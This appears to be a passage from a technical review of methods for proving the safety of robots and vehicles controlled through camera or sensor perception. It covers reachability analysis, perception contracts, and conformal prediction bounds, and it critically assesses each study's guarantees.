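The network's unsafe set was larger than that of the controller it imitated, partly because the imitation is imperfect and partly because the limits on the network's output are loose. The guarantee also has a small gap, because the computer evaluates the controller only at grid points about 20 cm apart along the course and 10 cm apart across it. The network could behave differently between those points.

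### When to switch on the lights

To decide how long the rover can drive in the dark, Lin and colleagues first compute the unsafe set for an error of zero. From any state outside this set, the rover is safe as long as its lights are on. They then use this set as the failure set in a second calculation where the error grows with time. For each state, this gives the earliest time the growing error could carry the rover into the set, which is the deadline for turning the lights on.

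The rover can use this result despite its uncertainty because its exact state is available when the lights go out. It can look up the safe duration for that state and then needs only a clock. In the simulations, runs that had ended in collisions without lights became safe, and the rover still spent significant periods in the dark. The lights came on slightly earlier with the neural network than with the original controller.

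The plan depends on how fast the error is assumed to grow. Camera-based estimates can get worse suddenly, for instance when the ground has few visible features, and the rover would not detect that the error was growing faster than expected. The guarantee also requires the lights to bring the error back to zero immediately.

### Why random simulation missed unsafe states

Lin and colleagues compared their unsafe set for the original controller with random simulation. They simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state, with errors drawn at random from within the bound, and recorded the smallest margin to a collision. The simulations missed many unsafe states. For several of these, the equation provided the sequence of errors that leads to a collision.

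Random simulations can miss the worst case because random errors tend to cancel out, while the worst errors keep pushing in the harmful direction. Suppose a collision requires the error to be in the harmful half of its range for 20 steps in a row, and the simulation draws a new error at every step. Such a sequence occurs about once in a million runs, so 10,000 runs have only a 1 percent chance of including it.

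The estimates hardly changed after the first tenth of the runs, but they had settled only on what is likely under random errors. Real errors may persist for much longer, so the stable estimates don't show that the simulations had found everything.

### A comparison with a set-based tool

Most earlier methods for checking neural controllers track a set of possible states from one time step to the next. Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV, a widely used tool of this kind. They used a simpler test with one obstacle and fixed error bounds of 0.5 m in each position coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading, and both methods analysed the same small network. The volumes in the table combine the two position coordinates and the heading.

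| Period | Unsafe set, Hamilton-Jacobi (m²·rad) | Unsafe set, NNV (m²·rad) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

NNV's unsafe sets were larger because it enclosed the possible states in a box at every step. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. The next step starts from this larger box, so the excess builds up. The Hamilton-Jacobi method stores a value at each grid point and does not need to enclose the possible states.

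A more precise setting of NNV reduced the ratio at one second to 2.0, but the number of sets grew so quickly that longer periods were impractical. The Hamilton-Jacobi calculation took about half a minute on a graphics processor, while NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. But this test has only three state variables, which suits a grid. Methods that follow sets do not need a grid over all states, so the comparison could differ for a system with many variables.

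### Modelling the camera with a generative network

Lin and colleagues assume nothing about the images except that the resulting errors stay within the bound. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) instead built a model of the taxiing aircraft's camera images.

The researchers trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that resemble its training data. It takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. It produces greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, the format that the controller's network uses. The researchers trained it on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway.

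Joining the image generator to the controller's network gives one network whose inputs are position, heading and the generator's two extra numbers, instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification program calculated the lowest and highest steering angles over all states in the cell and all values of the two extra numbers. They used these ranges to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. A cell is safe if no sequence of these steps leads off the runway.

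They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds. The calculation allows for any image the generator can produce at each step, so it covers whole runs without assuming independence. It can also be less conservative than a single error bound, because the possible errors differ from state to state.

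The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce. To check how well these represent real images, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the closest image that the generator could make. One version of the generator failed this test because it produced only views from between two dashes of the centreline. A safety proof for that version would not have covered the rest of the runway. In the version they used, Katz and colleagues excluded the most extreme values of the two extra numbers, which often produced unrealistic images. They report that this did not significantly reduce the match with the training images.

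However, the network can respond differently to two images that are only a small distance apart. In *GUARDIAN*, small deliberate changes to the images steered the simulated aircraft into danger. The training images also all come from the same simulator, so the test provides no evidence about other weather or a real camera.

Faster control makes this kind of proof harder. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues repeated the analysis with a modified method and could verify 90 percent of the states at one control update per second, 76 percent at ten and none at 100. The percentage falls because the calculation at each step overestimates the range of states the aircraft could reach, and these overestimates build up over more steps, not because steering more often makes the aircraft less safe.

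They then treated the control as continuous and replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an allowance for error. This raised the verified share to 83 percent. But when they tried to confirm the allowances with network verification programs, about 80 percent of the checks produced no answer, so most of the result lacks a complete proof.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced the excess by analysing several steps together as one large network. The older method's calculated region for where the aircraft could end up was 175 percent larger. They also introduced a harder test, in which a car has to brake for an obstacle it detects through a camera. Their method left 38 percent of the car's 10,000 cells undecided.

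By September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues had decided all of these cells using the same image generator, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. They also built a new image generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting, so engineers can tell which conditions a proof covers. For the taxiing aircraft, the new generator reproduced unseen images more accurately than the one from 2021, with about a fifth as many parameters. It too learned from simulated images, and no proof connects its output to what a real camera would see.

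### Searching simulated images for failures

Chakraborty and Bansal used the X-Plane simulator directly instead of the image generator. They rendered the camera image for each of about a million states on a grid, then passed each image through the aircraft's network and steering law to get the controller's action at every grid point. Those actions are enough to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation numerically. The calculation has no error term because each action already includes the effect of the network's error on that image.

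The unsafe set was unusually large at one place along the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from there, the aircraft followed a marking at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline, and left the runway. After they covered the marking in the images, the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting point. It was also safe there at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Further along the runway, the aircraft failed at night because the centreline was too dark, but succeeded in the morning.

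Random simulation took 145 runs on average to find the failure at the marking once. The full reachability analysis took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a run from every grid state. The analysis is faster because it needs only one image per state, whereas each simulated run needs a new series of images.

The approach assumes that the simulator shows what the real camera would see and that each state has only one possible image at a given time of day. It can also miss failures that occur only between grid points, so it provides weak evidence that a state is safe. The failures it finds are more reliable because engineers can replay them in the simulator and look at the images that caused them.

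A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), uses these failures to train a detector that hands control to a fallback controller when a failure seems likely. It also retrains the original network on the failure cases.

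## An aircraft landing by camera, with error sets learned from data

The taxiing network made unusually large errors near the edge of the runway, but Lin and colleagues applied the same error bound at every position. A *perception contract* lets the bound vary by specifying, for each true state, the set of estimates that the perception software may return. Sayan Mitra's research group at the University of Illinois developed the idea with several collaborators. In 2023, members of the group applied it to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera.

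### Splitting the proof in two

A contract M assigns a set of permitted estimates M(x) to each state x. It has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance*: in every state the aircraft can reach, and under all the conditions considered, the actual estimate lies in M(x).
- *Correctness*: the aircraft stays safe even if the estimate can be anything in M(x).

Conformance is easier to achieve with wide sets, and correctness with narrow ones.

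Computer scientists call this an *assume-guarantee* argument, because the safety of the whole system follows from an assumption about one part. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) explains that engineers can prove correctness with standard verification tools but can only test perception for conformance, not prove it, because nobody has a formal description of which images belong to which state.

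The proof is by induction on time. Let Reach(t) be the set of all states the aircraft could be in at step t if every estimate in M(x) were possible. If the true state x is in Reach(t), conformance puts the estimate in M(x), so the next state is in Reach(t + 1). The aircraft starts in Reach(0), so its state is in Reach(t) at every step t. Correctness means that every Reach(t) lies in the safe region.

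Perception has to conform to the contract in every state the aircraft can reach, but those states depend on the estimates that the contract is supposed to limit. Requiring conformance on a larger region that certainly contains the reachable states resolves this apparent circularity, and a rough approximation of that region is enough. Suppose perception conforms throughout the safe region and every Reach(t) lies inside that region. The aircraft then cannot leave, because it would first need a non-conforming estimate while still inside.

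The permitted error depends on how much harm it can do. A car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a larger error than a car at the lane's edge. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, an earlier study of lane keeping, Hsieh, Li and colleagues therefore estimated the centre of each error set from data and made the set as large as the safety requirement allowed. They then measured the share of real estimates that fell inside, which exceeded 90 percent in parts of the state space.

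Surprisingly, the match was poor in some very safe states, such as when the car was centred and aligned with the lane. Astorga and colleagues describe a likely reason. If the proof requires the car to move closer to the centre line at every step, even a tiny error near the line can put the car on the wrong side and make it steer away. They solved this by requiring the car to move closer only when it is further from the line.

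### Building a contract for the landing

The landing study instead uses data to determine the size of each error set, then checks safety. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft begins its approach about 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 m and descends at 10 m/s along a 3-degree slope. To stay safe, it must remain within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or else abandon the landing.

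The researchers varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1 is normal, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. Their algorithm builds the contract as follows.

1. Sample many combinations of state and lighting, and record the estimate that perception returns for each.
2. Fit a function that predicts the typical estimate in each state. This is the centre of M(x).
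3. Fit a radius around the centre so that a chosen share of the samples falls inside.
4. Compute the sets Reach(t). If they all stay inside the boxes, the contract is correct.
5. If a set lies partly outside its box, split the starting states into smaller groups, remove the lighting conditions that cause the largest errors, and fit the contract again.

If a set lies entirely outside its box, the algorithm stops and returns the starting states and lighting conditions as a counterexample. Removing bad conditions narrows the contract, while splitting the starting states makes the calculation of Reach(t) more precise.

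The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a share p̂ of n independent samples conforms, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share is at least

p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For a gap of at most one percentage point with 99.9 percent confidence, n has to be about 34,500, and the researchers used 40,000. The inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. The difference is probably small with so much data, but a separate test set would remove the doubt.

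For starting positions within a region 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, the algorithm found a correct contract after 12 rounds of refinement. In the remaining lighting conditions, 92.4 percent of the samples conformed, above the 90 percent target.

Most of the conditions the algorithm removed were very dark or very bright. It also removed conditions with near-normal ambient light and a sun angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare hid the points on the runway. At the same sun angles, perception worked well in dimmer ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the darkness.

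The researchers also analysed a drone that has to fly through a series of gates. It has 12 state variables, and the conditions were fog and darkness. Its perception was so sensitive to them that the researchers lowered the conformance target to 70 percent. The algorithm reached 72.4 percent after 23 rounds. Simulations of both systems agreed well with the analysis:

| Simulated system and conditions | Runs | Runs that broke the safety requirement |
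|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, conditions the algorithm kept | 30 | 0 |
| Aircraft, conditions it removed | 10 | 8 |
| Aircraft, counterexample from a larger starting region | 30 | 30 |
| Drone, conditions the algorithm kept | 20 | 0 |
| Drone, conditions it removed | 20 | 19 |

However, the proof probably doesn't explain the 30 safe landings. Of their roughly 30,000 estimates, 98.6 percent conformed and about 410 did not, an average of 14 violations per landing. The proof covers a landing only if every estimate conforms, so it covers hardly any of these unless the violations were concentrated in a few runs. Only one landing left the computed sets, and it still met the safety requirement. As in taxiing, a single bad estimate probably does little harm. Thirty safe landings are also too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 percent.

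In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) replaced the boxes with a *Lyapunov function*, which measures how far the aircraft is from its planned path. The contract is correct if, for every permitted estimate, this function decreases wherever the aircraft is outside a small region around the path. The aircraft then converges to within 3.6 m of the path. They found such contracts for simulated images and for Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, where they varied the light and the amount of snow.

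### From the estimate back to the state

A controller cannot look up M(x) during a flight because it doesn't know x. It needs the *inverse contract*, which maps an estimate y to all the states in which y is permitted:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x).

The consistent set contains every true state that could have produced a given estimate. For example, if a car's distance estimate is always within 10 percent of the true distance, an estimate of 30 m means that the obstacle is between 27.3 and 33.3 m away.

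In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) learned these error sets with *Gaussian processes*, a statistical method that predicts a value along with its uncertainty. For each state estimate, the method predicts the likely error in each state variable and how much that error varies. These predictions define an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95 percent probability.

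They then trained two neural networks together, a controller and a barrier function. The controller takes the centre of the ellipsoid as input, and the training penalises it if its action violates the barrier inequality at any sampled state inside the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is too large for any single action to satisfy the inequality throughout, the algorithm collects more perception data around that point and trains again. This adds data where accuracy matters for safety, much like the sampling rule for the Segway. If training still fails, the algorithm returns a list of problematic estimates, which engineers can use to improve the perception software.

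In one test in the CARLA simulator, a car had to stay within 3.5 m of the centre of its lane using a lane-detection network. It started in states from which it would leave the lane within a second if it did not steer. When the controller treated the estimates as exact, the car left the lane in 61 percent of the ten-second runs. Training with the ellipsoids lowered this share, and targeted sampling lowered it more than uniform sampling did with the same amount of data.

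Sun and colleagues caution that the 95 percent applies to each state separately, not to a whole run. The proof also requires the barrier inequality to hold at every state in every ellipsoid, but the training checks it at only 32 sampled states in each of 10,000 ellipsoids.

### A quadcopter that measures again when unsure

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tested an inverse contract on a real quadcopter. The quadcopter got its own position from a motion-capture system but had to find a landing pad with its camera. Most of the error arose because the camera and the motion-capture system were not synchronised, so the quadcopter combined an old image with a newer position.

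A neural network receives the quadcopter's state and the estimated position of the pad, and returns the centre c and shape matrix C of an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid contains every position y for which ‖C(y − c)‖ ≤ 1. Training minimises the sum of two penalties. One applies when the true position is outside the ellipsoid or only just inside, and the other grows with the ellipsoid's volume. Without the volume penalty, the network could always enclose the true position by returning an ellipsoid that fills the room.

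The researchers trained the network on 5,000 measurements and then increased the camera's image buffer, which made the images arrive later.

| Buffer size | Share of true positions outside the ellipsoid |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

The lowest figure is imprecise because each test had only about 300 measurements, so a single miss would be 0.33 percent. They interpret the steep rise as evidence that the ellipsoids are not needlessly large. The rise also shows how quickly a tight contract can fail, since four extra images in the buffer add a delay of only about 0.07 seconds at 60 images a second.

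To land safely, the quadcopter has to switch off its motors inside a box at the pad, 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high. If the ellipsoid fits in a box of that size, the quadcopter flies to the point directly above the ellipsoid's centre, level with its highest point, and switches off its motors. Otherwise it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. It landed safely in all ten attempts. It failed in nine of ten when the procedure was the same but the ellipsoid was fixed at a tiny size, so that the quadcopter relied on its first measurement.

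This is strong evidence that the ellipsoids were useful, even with so few runs. The quadcopter could also measure again when its state was uncertain, which an aircraft on its final approach may not have time to do. Nothing guarantees that a new measurement will be more accurate, so the state estimate might never become certain enough for the quadcopter to land.

A theorem in the paper gives an upper bound on the network's true error rate, but the bound is probably too loose to be informative. It includes a term that grows with the square root of the ratio of network parameters to samples. With roughly 11,000 parameters and 5,000 samples, the bound is likely to exceed 100 percent, so the support for the contract comes from the tests.

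### Acting on the riskiest state

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) give every state a risk score, select the riskiest state in the inferred set, and let the existing controller act as if that were the true state. This is simpler than using a robust barrier filter, which has to find an action that is safe for every state in the consistent set.

Their proof requires that the controller is safe with perfect perception, that the true state is in the inferred set, and that an action that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. Braking for an obstacle meets the last condition, but steering may not. For example, a car that could be near either edge of its lane has the same problem as the car in fog.

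Different dangers can also conflict. The riskiest state might have the car centred but too close to the vehicle ahead, while the real car is drifting out of its lane. The controller would then brake without correcting its steering. The researchers' risk score is the largest of several terms for lane position, heading and distance ahead. They chose the weights by trial and error and don't prove that the score meets the condition.

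The test in the CARLA simulator used a car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from another vehicle. Separate neural networks detect the vehicle ahead and the lane. A *Bayesian neural network*, whose weights are random rather than fixed, infers the set of possible true states. Each query gives a slightly different answer, and the answers together form the set. The training and validation data were 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving.

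The 54 test scenarios combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception networks, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear weather and unsafe in the other 45, which had fog, rain or darkness. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and caused no failures in clear weather. With the extra caution, the car took on average 2.8 percent longer to finish the corrected scenarios than with perfect perception.

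Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to true states outside the inferred set. But the results also depended strongly on the steering controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Still unsafe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit (steers towards a point ahead) | 15 | 9 |
| Stanley (steers by heading and lane position) | 15 | 3 |
| Simple kinematic controller | 15 | 0 |

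In separate test data, the inferred set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, so it probably missed the true state at some moments in the successful runs too. Whether a miss leads to a crash seems to depend on how the controller reacts to it, which this percentage does not measure.

### What a contract is worth if perception can break it

All these guarantees depend on conformance, which the researchers can measure only on samples. Peper and colleagues object that nobody had studied how perception contracts perform when the images differ from those used to build them, and that the contracts guarantee nothing in that case. The landing researchers acknowledge this limitation too. The quadcopter's image delay shows that even a small change can matter.

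In early 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported that Boeing planned to try the landing method on an experimental aircraft later that year. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief AI technologist, expected that one of the biggest challenges would be determining how uncertain the estimates are.

Defenders of the method reply that a contract is useful even if nobody can prove that perception meets it. Astorga and colleagues point out that it gives engineers a precise standard for testing perception, for example on a track with extra sensors that measure the true state. An estimate that meets the contract in such a test would have been safe in that run and also at other speeds or on a wet road, as long as the model covers those conditions. Engineers can also search for images whose estimates break the contract.

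The construction also shows when engineers should not use the system. The landing simulations support this, and engineers might not have expected glare to be a problem in nearly normal light.

But the map has only two dimensions, ambient light and sun angle. It doesn't cover a dirty lens or worn runway markings unless engineers add them as dimensions and collect new samples. To use the map, the crew or the aircraft has to measure the light and the sun's angle before the approach, with instruments that don't depend on the same camera software.

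## A small racing car with error bounds calibrated on past runs

The landing algorithm widened each error set until a chosen share of the recorded estimates fell inside. *Conformal prediction* also derives a bound from recorded errors, but adds a small correction that makes the stated probability valid for new cases, even with few recordings. *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) used it to keep a simulated model car from hitting the walls of a hallway. The car is a tenth the size of a real one and finds its position with a laser scanner.

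### From recorded errors to a bound

Engineers first run the system where they know the true state, for example in a simulator or a room with motion capture. They give each run a *score*, such as the largest estimation error during the run. They sort the scores and use one as the bound. With 99 runs and a miss rate of 5 percent, they use the 95th smallest score.

A new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded score, so the bound holds for the new run with a probability of 95 percent. With n scores and a miss rate of α, the rank is

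k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If k is greater than n, there are too few recordings for a finite bound. A miss rate of 5 percent requires at least 19 runs.

The argument assumes that the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the old and new scores is equally likely. Scores from independent runs of the same process are exchangeable. The argument holds for any error distribution and any neural network, though a poor network leads to a larger bound. Engineers can calibrate other scores in the same way, including the output of a classifier that predicts failures, as the section on a cooking robot explains.

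### The car in the hallway

The car's state consists of its two position coordinates and its heading. A neural network estimates these three values from 64 laser distances. Yang and colleagues added random noise that always makes the distances longer. They trained the network on 400,000 examples and calibrated it on another 12,500.

Their score is the error of a single estimate. Repeated scans from one known state show how far the estimates stray from it, but the car has to reason in the other direction, from an estimate to the states it could be in. It therefore needs a bound that holds at every state. Yang and colleagues calibrate a bound at each point of a grid, take the largest and add

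(L_p L_q + 1)·s,

where s is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. L_p limits how steeply the scan changes with the state, and L_q how steeply the network's output changes with the scan. Moving from a grid point to a state nearby changes the estimate by at most L_p L_q s and the true state by at most s.

For a miss rate of 25 percent, the error bound was 0.34, in a measure that combines metres and radians. Yang and colleagues rounded it up to 0.35 to allow for the car's movement until the next update, and used this value in the measurement-robust barrier condition that was also used for the Segway. In a straight hallway, the condition is equivalent to moving each wall inwards by 0.35 m, which leaves 0.8 m of the 1.5 m width.

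The car stayed safe in 93 of 100 simulated runs of 30 seconds. With an ordinary barrier filter, it stayed safe in only 16.

The theorem guarantees much less than the tests show. It guarantees a 75 percent probability of safety for each interval between updates, and 0.75 to the power of the number of intervals for a whole run. At the car's top speed of 1.4 m/s, the spare 0.01 m lasts only about 7 milliseconds. A 30-second run therefore has about 4,200 intervals, and its guaranteed probability of safety is practically zero. Guaranteeing 95 percent for the run would require a miss rate of about 1 in 80,000 per update. As in the simulated landings, a single large error probably seldom does harm.

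### One score for each run

Jahanshahi and Chen treat each whole run as one case and use its largest error as the score, which avoids multiplying probabilities. The calibrated bound then holds at every sampling time in a new run with the stated probability, regardless of how the errors within the run depend on each other.

Using one score per run also saves data. The example samples a 5-second run every 0.02 seconds, which gives 251 sampling times. If engineers calibrated each sampling time separately and added up the risks, each could have a miss rate of only 0.02 percent, and calibrating to that rate would take about 5,000 runs. With one score per run, 19 runs are enough for a finite bound.

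Between samples, the error may grow. Suppose it grows at a rate of at most L times its current size, plus a constant w that covers disturbances and noise. *Grönwall's inequality* states that the error can then never exceed the solution in which it always grows at this maximum rate. Starting from a bound r, the error after a time τ is at most

r·e^(Lτ) + (w/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1).

If r is 0.1, L is 0.5 per second and w is 0.2 per second, the bound after 0.1 seconds is about 0.105 + 0.021 = 0.126. With one second between samples, it would reach 0.42.

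Jahanshahi and Chen shrink the safe set by this growing bound and compute a value function for the estimate, using a version of the reachability equation from the taxiing aircraft. The resulting filter keeps the true state safe for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 − α, under these assumptions:

- The new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, and engineers know the true states in the calibration runs.
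- The limits on sensor noise, on error growth and on the estimator's response to measurement errors are all correct.
- The true state starts in the safe set, and the estimate starts in the smaller set that the filter can keep safe.
- The filter finds an action that meets its safety condition at every moment, without a slack variable.

In the case study, a vehicle moves in a plane and must pass between round obstacles. It measures its position to within 0.1 along each axis but does not measure its velocity. From 500 runs and a miss rate of 5 percent, Jahanshahi and Chen obtained an error bound of 0.0742. Growth between samples adds less than 0.001, so an obstacle with a radius of 2 hardly gets bigger. The allowance for disturbances to the estimate's own motion is larger, at about 0.41 per second. They report that the vehicle was safe in more than the guaranteed 95 percent of runs, but do not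 give the exact share.

The error bound is less robust than the reachability calculation, which is designed for the worst case. The estimator never corrects its velocity estimate, so disturbances to the vehicle's acceleration accumulate in the velocity error. In the calibration runs, the disturbances were random and largely cancelled out, but a steady push of 0.1, the largest the model allows, would take the velocity error past 0.0742 in about three quarters of a second. The probability therefore applies only to disturbances like those in the calibration runs.

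The same push would make the error grow at 0.1 per second, about seven times the case study's limit of 0.0146. The faster growth matters little when samples arrive every 0.02 seconds, but the growth limit is not a true worst case either.

### Bounds that depend on the state

A bound based on the largest error in a run can be much too wide for most of the run. If a car's position estimate is off by up to 2 m in one dark tunnel and by 20 cm everywhere else, a single bound makes the car keep an extra 2 m from obstacles on every road.

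*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) divides the state space into regions and calibrates an error bound for each. A run's score for a region is its largest error while the system is in that region. If the bound for region i fails in at most a fraction αᵢ of runs, the chance that any bound fails during a run is at most the sum of these fractions, so engineers can divide the 5 percent among the regions.

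More regions make each bound more specific but leave each region a smaller share of the 5 percent. If 1,500 calibration runs all visit every region, a single region would use the 75th largest score, while each of seven regions with equal shares would use the tenth largest. Geng and colleagues search for good boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates. The search uses separate runs, so it does not bias the calibration.

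They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must drive back and forth to climb a hill. One neural network estimates the car's position from images, and another controls the car. They blurred the images to simulate poor sensing conditions, such as bad lighting, and the resulting estimation errors varied widely with the car's position. They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps and calculated which positions the car could reach at each step if the errors stayed within the bounds. The table compares the results with those of an earlier method whose bounds vary with time instead of state.

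| Error bounds | Total width of the reachable positions | Largest width at any step | Computing time | Coverage in 2,000 test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, best of four versions | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |

Using seven regions reduced the total width by 21 percent, with slightly higher coverage. The calculation took more than five times as much computing time, because it splits whenever the reachable positions cross a boundary between regions. Using only two regions gave much worse results than the time-based bounds, so the method depends on having enough regions to separate the good areas from the bad. Letting the miss rates vary between regions made little further difference.

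The calculation follows the true state, so it can look up the region directly. A filter has only an estimate, which may put the system in the wrong region. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, therefore sort the errors by the estimated state. Their robots follow a leader and must keep it in view of their cameras. Position errors are larger and more variable when the leader is near the edge of the image, which is also where an error is most likely to make the robot lose sight of the leader. A single bound calibrated on all estimates can be too wide in the middle of the image and too narrow near the edge. In simulation, the robots kept formation more successfully and more accurately with separate bounds than with a single one.

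### What the 95 percent refers to

The probability is an average over both the calibration runs and the new run. Once engineers record their 99 runs, the bound is fixed, and it may cover more or less than 95 percent of future runs. If the runs are independent, about one in 40 sets of 99 runs gives a bound that covers less than 90 percent of future runs.

Engineers can ask for more certainty by choosing a higher rank. One formula replaces the miss rate α with

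α − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the accepted chance of a misleading calibration set. If both α and δ are 5 percent, this requires at least 600 runs.

Calibration also requires the true states. A simulator provides them exactly, but measuring them on a real car takes extra instruments, which engineers can rarely install everywhere the car will drive. If they calibrate in a simulator instead, the probability applies to simulated runs.

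The guarantee also requires the new run to come from the same process as the calibration runs. It still applied to the blurred images in the Mountain Car test, even though the network had trained on sharp ones, because the calibration images had the same blur. If the blur had appeared only after calibration, the guarantee would not have applied.

### When the filter changes the runs

A safety filter can break this assumption by itself. Engineers calculate an error bound from recorded runs and build it into the filter. The filter then takes the car to different places at different speeds, where the errors may be larger. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an *endogenous distribution shift*, because it comes from a change in the controller, not in the outside world. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which studies adaptive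 cruise control, concludes that any filter changed in this way needs either a new calibration or another bound on the shift.

Jahanshahi and Chen recorded their runs with the filter already active and repeated the calibration until the bound stabilized. In their example, the filter could not affect the errors anyway, because the controller's input affects the vehicle and its estimator identically and so cancels out of the error. Most systems that use cameras lack this property, since the controller influences the images the camera captures.

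The grid that Yang and colleagues used avoids the problem because a bound that holds at every state remains valid wherever the car goes, as long as the noise at each state stays the same. But for a useful guarantee over the whole 30-second run, they would need more than 80,000 scans at every grid point. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses regions instead of single states. A new controller may visit different parts of a region, so the method widens each region's bound.

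*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a calibrated margin can even make a safe system unsafe. The paper deals with errors in the dynamics model and assumes the state is known exactly, but the circular dependence is the same. In its example, a system must keep a single variable x at or above zero. The model assumes that a positive input increases x, but it actually decreases x.

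The original controller applies an input of −0.3, which happens to push x up, so every run is safe. The model error stays below about 1.34 in 90 percent of these runs. A barrier filter with this margin requires a positive input of at least 0.84 to keep x away from zero. In the real system, this input moves x towards zero, and every run becomes unsafe within about 1.2 seconds. The larger input also increases the model error, which exceeds the bound in every new run.

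The proposed repair changes the margin in rounds and limits how much each change can affect the errors. Let r be the present margin and q the bound calibrated on runs with that margin. Suppose that changing the margin by some amount can raise a run's largest error by at most κ times that amount. The next margin r′ is then large enough if

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

For example, if r is 1, q is 0.5 and κ is 0.3, the smallest valid margin is about 0.62. Reducing the margin straight to 0.5 would leave no allowance for the errors that the new controller might add.

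Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, the next controller stays safe for a whole run with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires that the filter can satisfy its barrier condition with the new margin. If κ is below one third, the margin settles close to the value that matches the errors of the controller using it.

They simulated a robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with a target coverage of 90 percent.

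| How the margin was set | Runs in which the error stayed within the margin |
|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 66.8% |
| Recalibrated each round, without an allowance for the change | 87.2% |
| Recalibrated with the allowance | 99.8% |

The repair kept coverage above the target, but the robot never collided under any of the three margins. The test therefore supports the claim about coverage but doesn't show that the repair prevents accidents. Coverage was very high partly because the formula uses a stricter rank than the ordinary rule. With 200 runs per round, it selects the 198th smallest score instead of the 181st.

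The proof depends mainly on κ. Engineers have to derive it from limits on how steeply the true dynamics and the controller can change, although the true dynamics are unknown. The derived value also grows exponentially with the length of the run, so for long runs it can be too large to be useful. Engineers can instead estimate κ from data, with some loss of confidence. To use the repair for a camera-based estimator, they would also have to limit how much a change of controller can increase the largest estimation error, which depends on the images the camera captures under the new controller.

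An earlier paper by the same group, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), applies the idea to a car among pedestrians. If the car drives more aggressively, people walk differently, so predictions calibrated on a cautious car no longer apply. The method limits how far each new plan can change the pedestrians' paths and gives a safety guarantee for every round. It has to start with a margin already known to be safe, which engineers can usually ensure by making the margin very large.

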